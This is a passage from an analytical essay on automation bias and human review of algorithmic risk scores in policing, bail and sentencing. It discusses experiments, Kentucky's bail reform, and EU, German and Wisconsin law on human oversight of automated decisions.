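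An earlier experiment by John Howard and colleagues helps explain how this happens. Volunteers judged pairs of faces as more similar if they had first learned that a computer or a person had declared a match, and it made no difference which. They could still tell matching pairs from different ones about as well as before, but they needed less similarity to call a pair a match. In a search of millions of photos, where most candidates are innocent strangers, even a slightly lower standard could produce many more false identifications.

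### Lay people given a pretrial score

The scores in the face experiments were random, so they could only mislead people. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people could make better predictions using a score that worked about as well as those in American courts, with an area under the curve of 0.67.

The participants were 554 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely they were to miss court or be arrested again if released. The profiles listed race, gender and the five facts the model used, such as age and number of earlier arrests. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw the model's score. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew which of them had missed court or been arrested again.

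Green and Chen gave each prediction a mark:

mark = 1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. For a defendant who kept to the terms, a prediction of 0% gets a mark of 1, a prediction of 50% gets 0.75 and a prediction of 100% gets 0. Participants earned more money for higher marks, so they had a reason to give honest estimates.

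| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Share of well-behaved defendants wrongly rated high risk | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people would have done even better by copying it. Among the 156 who described their method, the ten who followed the score completely had the highest average mark, 0.81, and the nine who ignored it had the lowest, 0.77.

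Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on the score. The more confident they were in their predictions, the worse they tended to do, and their opinion of the score's accuracy was unrelated to how accurate it had been for the defendants they saw. They did have a fair idea of how strongly the score had influenced them.

To measure that influence, Green and Chen compared the average predictions of the two groups for the same defendant:

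influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 42%, the score has raised the estimate by 12 points out of a 20-point gap, so its influence is 0.6. The measured average was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

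In these cases, seeing the score raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This gap is small, and it is statistically significant when every prediction counts separately but not when each defendant counts once. Participants also adjusted the score upwards more often for black defendants (30% of the time) than for white defendants (22%). This second difference seems to come from criminal records, which were longer on average among the black defendants and which the score already included.

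The experiment shows that people given the same facts as a model tend to make its predictions worse, and can't tell that they are doing so. That doesn't mean police officers should simply obey their scores. Apart from race and gender, the participants knew nothing about a defendant that the model didn't, so they had no chance to spot a broken leg, the kind of rare and decisive fact that Meehl thought should override a formula.

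Knowledge of the field may help people use a score well. Manuel Portela and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict who would return to prison within two years of release in Catalonia, with and without a version of the region's risk tool. Some participants came from a website for paid tasks, and others were students or professionals in fields such as criminology, social work and data science. The tool's advice improved both groups' predictions, most clearly those of the specialists. Professionals who used the real tool at work didn't want it to decide alone, but thought it useful for training and for checking difficult cases. They too predicted from written profiles, without meeting the prisoner.

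### Screeners who had more than the score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test that would have been unethical to run deliberately. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, the screener also saw a score from 1 to 20, computed from county records. If the score for the child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screener needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate.

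For more than a year, the system miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, often recording a zero where the family's file contained something else. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, all cases in which the law left the decision to the screener.

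Screeners investigated 66% of the reports that the system flagged as needing a supervisor's permission to drop, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest.

Their choices seem to have been good. Among the families in that range whom investigators visited, the county decided to provide services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, but in only 15% of the others.

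The screeners had information that the faulty calculation lacked. They heard the call, in which a teacher or neighbour might describe a child's injuries or a parent's behaviour. They could also check the family's correct history in the county's records, and so see the real number of earlier contacts with child protection if the software had counted zero. They had learned to read these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

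Screeners may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. A screener who never looks at the score, but listens carefully to the calls, might investigate 70% of the reports that really are high-risk and 40% of the others. She would then investigate 70% of the reports that the system flags correctly and 40% of those it flags by mistake, so she would appear to be correcting its errors even though she hadn't noticed any.

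The real screeners did pay some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after it arrived, but among reports that belonged in the top band, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They still seem to have kept enough independence to resist many of the tool's mistakes.

The errors that the screeners corrected came from wrong facts about the past, and the right facts were in a file. Most of a risk score's errors have a different cause, since even a model with perfect data will give a low score to some people who later do something terrible. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the displayed score mainly against the model's own corrected score, so their results provide much less evidence about whether screeners could recognise these failures. Similarly, police officers who read a file may discover that a clerk has attached somebody else's convictions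 to it, but they will find it much harder to see that a correctly scored man is about to become violent.

People may also catch one kind of error more readily than another. The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low, but showed little sign of spotting ones that were too high, except near the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland in which human mistakes had made some recommended sentences too long and others too short. Judges tended to discount those that were too long, but were more likely to go along with those that were too short for violent offences. A screener probably worries most about leaving a child in danger, while a judge may worry more about an unjustly long sentence.

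### What changes people's behaviour

People seem to be misled less by a wrong score if they judge the case before seeing the score. Ujué Agudo, the Spanish researcher who recommends this order, tested it with colleagues in two experiments published in 2024. Participants judged defendants in simulated cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly if they received it before giving their own judgement.

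Forming a view before considering the score may help less when the advice is mostly good. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who did this did no better than people who used the score as a starting point, and both groups averaged 0.79. Participants chose their own method, so this isn't a fair test, but it suggests that an independent first view helps most when the person has information the model lacks. Writing that view down also lets a supervisor see later whether the score changed it.

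Some fingerprint examiners have proposed hiding match scores and shuffling the candidates. This would remove the influence of the top position, but it would also discard useful information, because the software's first choice is correct more often than its twentieth. An agency could reveal the ranking after the examiner has recorded a conclusion about every candidate. Nobody seems to have tested whether this catches enough errors to justify the extra time.

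Explanations have been disappointing. Besides the Dutch escape-route experiment, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested them with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people. Participants saw an AI system's choice of an area where police should expect crime, along with notes like those officers keep in their diaries. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one in text, pictures or both.

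The explanations gave the system's confidence, what information it might lack, how much each factor had contributed and what had happened in a similar case. None of the formats helped people judge when to trust the system. The combination of text and pictures made the retired officers trust it more, but they didn't make better decisions. The result for police is very weak evidence because it comes from 12 officers spread over four conditions, while the result for lay people rests on a much larger group.

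These explanations included statements of uncertainty, so the experiment also gives some reason to doubt that such statements help. It can't show what would happen if a force replaced a single score with a range, or with a plain statement such as "seven in ten people with this score did not reoffend". Such a statement would reduce false precision even if it didn't change any decisions.

Explanations may fail partly because they often give people nothing to check. The Dutch officers read that robbers often flee by motorway, which they already knew. The English officers in Marciniak's interviews, by contrast, could open the case file and see that a woman's high score came from an arrest that led nowhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the zeros in Allegheny County, or might have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the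 original records.

Time pressure has a more consistent effect. List position influenced fingerprint examiners most when they made their comparisons quickly, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research linking time pressure and complex tasks to excessive reliance on computers. A police force that buys a score to save time may therefore create the conditions in which officers are least likely to notice the score's mistakes.

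Feedback on outcomes should help people learn when to trust a score, but it can also mislead them. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research finding that people who see an algorithm repeat a mistake often stop using it, even if it is still more accurate than they are. The feedback police get is especially incomplete. Marciniak's interviewees justified their faith in the scores with stories of surprising predictions that came true. Officers would also notice if a low-scoring person committed a murder, but they rarely hear about the hundreds of high-scoring people who did nothing. Useful feedback would have to cover everyone officers assessed, including the people they left alone.

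There is less evidence about training. The Towson psychologists note that many agencies let staff use face searches without any training in facial recognition, and that it is unclear whether training can make people much better at comparing faces. The screeners' experience suggests the more modest aim of teaching staff to read the original records and decide without a score before they ever see one.

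How managers react to mistakes also shapes behaviour. Experiments cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found less automation bias among people who expected to answer for their decisions. But if officers must justify ignoring a high score but not following one, accountability encourages them to follow it. Organisations can also use similar software in different ways. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a comparison of crime-prediction systems in Berlin, where the software tightened control from above, and Amsterdam, where officers kept room for their own judgement.

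### When to expect deference, selective use or correction

People are most likely to defer to a score when the comparison is difficult and they have little else to judge by, such as an examiner looking at a blurred face beside a score of 98, or an officer with ten minutes and no access to the file. Fear of being blamed for missing a warning makes deference more likely. If the score is accurate and the person has no information beyond what the model used, deferring may give the best result available, but the human approval then adds no protection.

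People are most likely to use a score selectively when they already have a firm opinion and can't test it. An officer who has policed a neighbourhood for 20 years may reject bad advice for good reasons, but may also accept a wrong score because it fits a prejudice. Neither the officer nor a supervisor can easily tell these cases apart. A fairer model won't solve this, because people may discount the scores that contradict their beliefs.

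The best evidence that people can correct scores well comes from Allegheny County, where the screeners had separate information, the skill to interpret it and permission to disagree with the score. All three seem necessary. Spanish officers interview the victim themselves and so often have information that VioGén lacks, but they can't lower a risk level they think is too high. Detroit's detectives had the authority to reject a match, but didn't look for the evidence that would have given them reason to.

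## Kentucky bail decisions: whether a recommendation shields the person who decides

A judge who releases a defendant on a computer's advice can cite that advice if the defendant then commits a crime. Many scholars therefore predict that advice shields the person who follows it. If the idea of the moral crumple zone is right, the public will instead blame the judge for the system's mistake. A judge may follow advice they would otherwise have rejected if they feel it shields them from blame.

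In 2011 Kentucky began advising judges on what to do with a risk score that was already available to them, so researchers could study the effect of the advice separately from that of the score.

### The 2011 reform

Kentucky judges usually make the first bail decision by phone. A court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates the risk score and describes the case to the judge, who decides in a few minutes whether to require money for release.

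The score at the time came from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points. A missed court date, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two each. A defendant with only these four factors would have 13 points, the top of the "moderate" range. One earlier felony conviction would raise the score to 14, which counted as "high". Officers told judges only the level.

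House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level. It recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2024) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the cut-off was a political choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, lawmakers would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

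### How blame can change a decision

Suppose a judge releases a defendant whenever

chance of failure × blame for a failure < benefit of release

where a failure is a new arrest or a missed court date. Set the benefit at 1 and the blame at 5, and the judge releases anyone whose chance of failure is below 20%. If a favourable recommendation halves the blame, the limit rises to 40%.

| | Blame if a released defendant fails | Judge releases below |
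|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 5 | 20% |
| Release recommended | 2.5 | 40% |
| High score, which makes release look reckless | 10 | 10% |

The judge releases a defendant with a 30% chance of failure only if the recommendation is favourable, although the evidence about him is the same in every row. In the last row, the judge keeps a defendant with a 15% chance in jail because his score is high. The judge still believes the chance is 15%, and would have released him if nobody had calculated a score.

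Albright's own model is similar but adds an asymmetry. If a judge jails somebody who would have behaved well, nobody can see the mistake. A judge worried about reputation is therefore too cautious from the start, and a recommendation to release may correct this. But if a blame of 5 fairly reflected the harm that failures do, halving it makes the judge careless with other people's safety. The model doesn't establish whether the recommendation corrects excess caution or causes carelessness.

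### A large change that faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published the first major study of the reform in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), her main finding was that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform. The rise was larger among those at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy also noticed judges overriding the tool.

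Stevenson compared decisions before and after the reform, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. For example, the bill, which was about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That change probably didn't cause the increase in lenient decisions, because removing the most minor cases from the courts should make judges look harsher.

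The later decline could mean that the recommendation stopped protecting judges from blame. If a few released defendants committed notorious crimes and voters blamed the judges despite the recommendation, the blame in the model might return from 2.5 to 4, and the limit for release would fall from 40% to 25%. But judges may simply have gone back to old habits. Kentucky also replaced its risk tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so the decline happened partly under a different score. The decline therefore doesn't clearly support either prediction about blame.

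### Separating the advice from the score

Albright studied more than 130,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. She left out offences that police were supposed to handle with citations under the bill.

Her first method used high-risk defendants as a comparison group, because the reform gave judges no new recommendation for them. She measured how much more often judges waived money bail for other defendants after June 2011, and subtracted any change for high-risk defendants. The recommendation increased release without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a starting point of 31%.

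Her second method compared defendants close to the cut-off. After the reform, those just below it were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The whole gap can't be attributed to the recommendation, because defendants just above the cut-off were also labelled "high risk" and more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.1 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation. That is a large effect, given that judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off.

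The main difficulty is that judges didn't have to consider the risk level before the reform, so the law may have given them new information as well as advice. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Crossing that boundary changed decisions by 6.7 points before the reform and 8.3 points after it. Dividing the first number by the second suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation from 7.6 points to 6.2.

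She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk, yet judges waived money bail for only 66% of them before the reform. The recommendation raised this by 14 to 15 percentage points.

These estimates use less than three months of data from before the reform, so the baseline figures are imprecise. The main estimate, the increase for people near the cut-off, has also fallen from 50% in Albright's draft of March 2024 to 40% in a working paper from the same year and 30–40% in a later abstract. Even a 30% increase is large for a recommendation that gave most judges no new information about the defendant.

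### Cover, obedience or convenience

Albright's results are strong evidence that a recommendation does more than give judges information. They are weaker evidence that it shields judges from blame, because she measured judges' decisions, not whom anyone blamed for them.

Some judges do seem to want protection from blame. Albright cites a report that after bail reforms in New York City, judges there routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That crime had no bearing on the next defendant's risk, but it may well have reminded judges of what could happen to them.

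Kentucky's judges might also have changed their behaviour for reasons other than blame. Some may have believed that they ought to follow the legislature's recommendation. Others may have found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason on the phone, although the reason took only a few words. All of these explanations fit Albright's numbers. In the March 2024 draft, Albright writes that recommendations may provide "reputational cover", but the later abstract says only that they may change "the cost of certain decisions", which covers effort and duty as well as fear of blame.

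A better test would compare judges facing a serious election challenge with judges who had no opponent. If the risk of blame from voters affects judges' decisions, those facing a challenge should respond more to a recommendation that protects them. Albright collected data on contested elections, but used the data to study why the reform helped white defendants more than black ones.

The recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for black defendants. Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the recommendation in every case, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because black defendants had higher risk scores on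 average.

Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expected the recommendation to give them less political cover. This is possible, but racially mixed counties in Kentucky also tend to be urban. After she controlled for whether a county was rural, the link between a judge's response and the share of black defendants was no longer statistically significant.

Kentucky does not test the reverse case, in which a high score exposes a judge to more blame for releasing a defendant, because the law gave no advice about high-risk defendants and judges treated them much as before. The evidence from elsewhere is mostly anecdotal. Milwaukee's district attorney, for example, faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people, and critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

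*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) is more systematic, drawing on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges described citing scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions while under public scrutiny. A judge who cites the score only when it supports detention is protected by it without having to follow it. This supports the shield prediction, at least as far as judges' own beliefs go.

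Judges can still disagree with a recommendation, even when it strongly shields them from blame. Roughly half of Kentucky's lower-risk defendants still faced money bail after the reform. In a trial of the Public Safety Assessment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. They would presumably have made many of the same decisions without them.

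### Whom the public blames

If judges act on a fear of blame, it matters whether that fear is accurate. Researchers can test this by asking people whom they blame for a decision that went badly, while varying only the advice the official received.

The police experiments are relevant to this question but don't answer it. *Racism, responsibility and autonomy in HCI* (2019) asked people about racist crime predictions made by either a human or an AI system. Participants thought the AI had significantly less autonomy than the human, but they assigned the two similar responsibility, with no significant difference. This gives little support to the idea that people excuse a machine and look for a human to blame. But the experiment didn't include an officer who could accept or reject the prediction.

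Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, compared reactions to a policing decision made by an officer with reactions to the same decision made by an algorithm. People considered it less fair and less appropriate when the algorithm decided, so a police chief who hopes a score will make an unpopular decision look neutral may be disappointed. Again, nobody in the experiment followed or overrode a score, and a decision can seem unfair without anyone being to blame for it. No published police experiment seems to have directly tested whether a score's recommendation shields the officer who decides from blame.

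The closest test is Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, in which 2,765 Americans in two samples read about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Everyone then rated how much they blamed the judge.

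Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had received advice, whether or not the judge followed it. Following an algorithm that recommended probation raised blame by 9% of the scale, and overriding one that recommended prison raised it by 6%. These increases did not differ significantly from each other or from those seen when the advice came from a probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but this didn't reduce the blame on the judge. The advice also didn't affect whether participants would vote for the judge.

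Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,423 new participants and found no significant effect of advice in either direction. The small increases in the first experiment may have been due to chance. The results are evidence against a shielding effect, because following bad advice did not protect the judge in any of the three samples. They also give judges less reason to fear overriding advice, at least on average.

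These results support only part of the crumple-zone prediction. The judge took full blame for following a faulty algorithm, but the algorithm was blamed too. The judge also had full power to refuse its advice, unlike a person in a true crumple zone.

Averages may also hide the voters a judge has most reason to worry about. In the second experiment, people with the greatest trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more for overriding the algorithm than people with the least trust did. Some participants seemed to object when the judge followed it, because they thought the judge had handed over a duty of the office. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this second finding because other differences between people can easily distort the results of the statistical method behind it.

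Kentucky's judges might have felt protected even though the participants in this experiment offered no protection. The experiment's algorithm only gave advice, while Kentucky's recommendation was written into law, so a judge could blame the legislature. Judges also faced the risk that a rival candidate would use an ignored score in an attack advert, whereas the participants read only a calm paragraph in a survey. Or the judges may have been wrong about how the public would react. A mistaken belief in protection affects decisions as much as a correct one, until something goes wrong and the judge is blamed anyway.

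### Votes, discipline and lawsuits

Officials may fear lawsuits and discipline as well as public blame. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, and disciplinary bodies rarely punish an honest mistake, so the most realistic threat to an elected judge in Kentucky is losing the next election. Police officers risk less from voters than judges do and more from their managers, who can discipline them for departing from policy.

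The different kinds of consequence can conflict. Suppose a police force's policy tells officers to act on high scores, and an officer arrests a man because of his score. The public may never hear about it, and an internal inquiry may find that the officer followed policy. A court could still rule the arrest unlawful, because a high score is not evidence that the man committed a particular crime. If the officer had ignored the score and the man had later killed somebody, the public might be furious even though the officer had done nothing unlawful.

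Fear of legal liability can also push people to follow a score. Albright cites a school therapist who was reluctant to go against software that rated a pupil as high risk. That fear could affect the pupil whether or not a court would have held the therapist liable.

An experiment that asks people how much they blame a judge can't show how a misconduct panel would treat an officer who overrode a score. No study seems to have compared how such panels treat officers who followed a score and officers who didn't.

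### A fair way to review decisions

Most reviews start after a disaster. This is unfair to people who release defendants, because only a release can end in a visible crime. Such reviews also leave out the harmless people who were jailed or watched because of a high score.

A fairer rule would be to review randomly selected cases, including those where the official followed the score and those where they overrode it, whether the defendant was released or detained. The reviewer would first read the file as it stood on the day, without the score, the decision or the outcome, and write down what they would have done. They would then see the score and the official's reasons, and judge whether the decision was reasonable given the time and information available. Hiding the outcome matters because an event that had a 10% chance of happening seems obvious in hindsight.

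Officials would have to give a short reason for following a score as well as for overriding it, as Eticas recommended for VioGén. Kentucky asked judges for a reason only when they rejected the recommendation. This had some justification there, because judges' concern for their reputations already pushed them towards detention and the recommendation pushed the other way. In policing, following a high score usually means more intrusion into someone's life, so asking for a reason only when officials override the score would add to the pressure to intervene.

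The reason should also state a fact about the case, such as "has a one-way ticket for Friday", rather than repeat the conclusion, as "flight risk" does. A reviewer can check such a fact, and the score may not include it.

A reviewer can learn from results by looking at many cases together. Suppose a judge releases 50 people against the score's recommendation, and the score gives each of them a 30% chance of failure. About 15 should fail if the judge has no useful information beyond the score. If only eight do, the judge is probably noticing something useful, and if 22 do, the overrides are probably making things worse. No single failure among the 50 shows that the judge was wrong. Overrides that put people in jail can't be checked as simply, which is another reason to review them from the case file.

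When Kentucky's legislature recommended release for everyone with fewer than 14 points, it could predict that some of them would miss court or commit crimes. The legislature should answer for the failures that its cut-off made inevitable, but a judge who follows such a recommendation should still answer for overlooking a decisive fact in the file.

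## Laws that require a human decision, and whether people can supply it

Many laws let police and courts use a computed score as long as a person makes the decision, but they differ in how much that person has to do. Some require only that a person take part. Others require reasons that would justify the decision without the score, a check of the result against known facts, or evidence of danger before anyone runs the software.

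### What a Wisconsin judge may do with a secret score

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report contained three COMPAS scores, all high. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long. The judge still gave "the risk assessment tools" as one reason for refusing probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and then five under supervision.

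The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. Loomis had argued that he couldn't show the scores were wrong without knowing how the company calculated them. The court answered that he could check the 21 answers listed in the report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the scores misleading. These options would let a defendant correct a wrong number of arrests, but not discover that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

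Even the state's lawyers didn't know exactly how COMPAS worked. They and Loomis disagreed about whether it treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court didn't resolve that disagreement, but it approved the use of sex on the ground that it made the scores more accurate.

The court did bar judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether somebody goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk people, and that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

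These limits are harder to apply than they look, because the court also allowed judges to use low scores to divert offenders from prison. Suppose two burglars would both go to prison, but the judge sends the one with the low score to a treatment programme. The other burglar then goes to prison because of a high score, even if the judge never says so.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Both are states of mind, which an appeal court can't observe. Loomis's judge said later that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, and the supreme court accepted this. It may well be true, but the judge said it while defending the sentence against a challenge, and nobody could repeat the hearing without the scores to check.

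Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to review. She complained that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had nevertheless refused a brief from the company that made it.

### When a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 sets the rules for police use of personal data. Article 11 bans decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may pass a law allowing such decisions, but the law must contain safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

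Article 11 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an officer spends ten seconds approving a score, the police can say that a human made the decision and that the article doesn't apply.

A dispute about a loan has weakened this argument. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights behind it secret, and pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

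The judges wanted to close a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation of her score. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have had to ask the bank, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

A similar gap exists in criminal justice, where the Basque judge who repeatedly tried to find out how police had reached a low score was in much the same position as the bank. But the SCHUFA ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't govern police work. Article 11 is similar enough that a lawyer could reasonably argue that it should be read the same way. If a court agreed, police scores would still be allowed, but only under a specific law with safeguards.

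It would also be harder to prove that police draw strongly on a score. Officers in Spain, for example, rarely change scores, but this may be because they agree with them.

### What a reviewer of passenger alerts must check

EU countries collect airline booking records and check them against police databases and preset criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the directive behind this system. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

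The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff who individually reviewed the people identified by the automated comparison found that at least five out of six were false matches, a precision of at most about 17%. The judges accepted this error rate partly because staff had to review every match before passing it to the police, and said that the system's suitability essentially depended on this review working properly.

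The requirements for this review are unusually specific. The reviewer must look for reasonable grounds to suspect the passenger of involvement in terrorism or serious crime, and must check that the match isn't discriminatory. If there are no such grounds, the reviewer must drop the match. Governments have to give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the reviewing unit must keep records so that others can check its work. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the computer's result, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

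The court also ruled out machine learning that changes its own criteria or weights without human review. If a reviewer can't find out why the software flagged a passenger, the result is hard to check and hard for the passenger to challenge. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, although police don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria at that stage.

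The protection that individual review gives depends on its quality. Suppose the software flags 600 passengers, 100 of them correctly, and two teams each review every match individually. The careful team clears 450 of the 500 innocent people and keeps 90 of the 100 correct matches, so 64% of the names it passes on are correct. The hurried team clears only 250 innocent people and keeps all 100 correct matches, so 29% of the names it passes on are correct.

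The five-in-six figure is encouraging because it shows that staff often reject the software's results, but it does not show that they reject the right ones. The software's real precision would be higher than reported if reviewers wrongly cleared some offenders, and lower if they left some innocent people flagged. The court also never said how many false matches would be too many (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

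### Germany's requirement of a danger before the search

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more concerned with what police know before they run the software. Its judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023) dealt with laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to analyse stored data automatically. Hesse's police were already using a Palantir platform, while Hamburg's had not yet introduced one.

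The court held that such an analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses, including people it never singles out. The seriousness of the interference depends largely on the kind and amount of data and the method of analysis, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities. Combining records on suspects, witnesses and victims to generate new suspicions is much more intrusive than searching a list of stolen cars for one number plate.

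A serious intrusion by police requires an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold only if they restrict the data and methods enough to make the intrusion less serious. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg neither required such a danger nor restricted the data and methods enough, so Germany's Constitutional Court found them unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to revise its own, as VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police* reported.

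Police data analysis in Germany has continued under new laws. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own platform, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Hesse amended its law that summer, and Bavaria passed one in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg in 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group that had helped bring the Hamburg case, filed new constitutional complaints against the laws in Hesse and Bavaria.

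A court can enforce this kind of rule by asking what police knew before they started the search. The rule is less useful for assessing the results. Even in a real emergency, an officer has to check whether a person linked to a gang is a member, a relative or a victim.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans some risk scores altogether. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

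For example, if police find a man's fingerprint at a burglary and use software to search for similar burglaries, the software is supporting an assessment that began with a fact. If the software instead picks him from a database because he is 19, unemployed and has friends with convictions, nothing links him to a crime, even if an officer signs the result.

Past convictions are a less clear case. They are verifiable, but they concern earlier crimes, not the one the software is predicting. The Act lists some tools for predicting reoffending as "high-risk" systems, which are legal but subject to extra duties, so lawmakers evidently didn't mean to ban every tool of this kind.

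One of these duties is human oversight under Article 14. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

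Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls what appears on the screen, but the police force controls the caseload, the time available and how managers treat an officer who disagrees with the score. A provider might satisfy its duty with good training material and a clear warning, and the force might still give officers two minutes per case. It would also be hard to prove that an officer had relied too heavily on a score, because often nobody knows what the right decision was.

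Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt police where this would be disproportionate. The rule will achieve little if the second person just approves the first person's work, as the supervisor in Robert Williams's case may have done.

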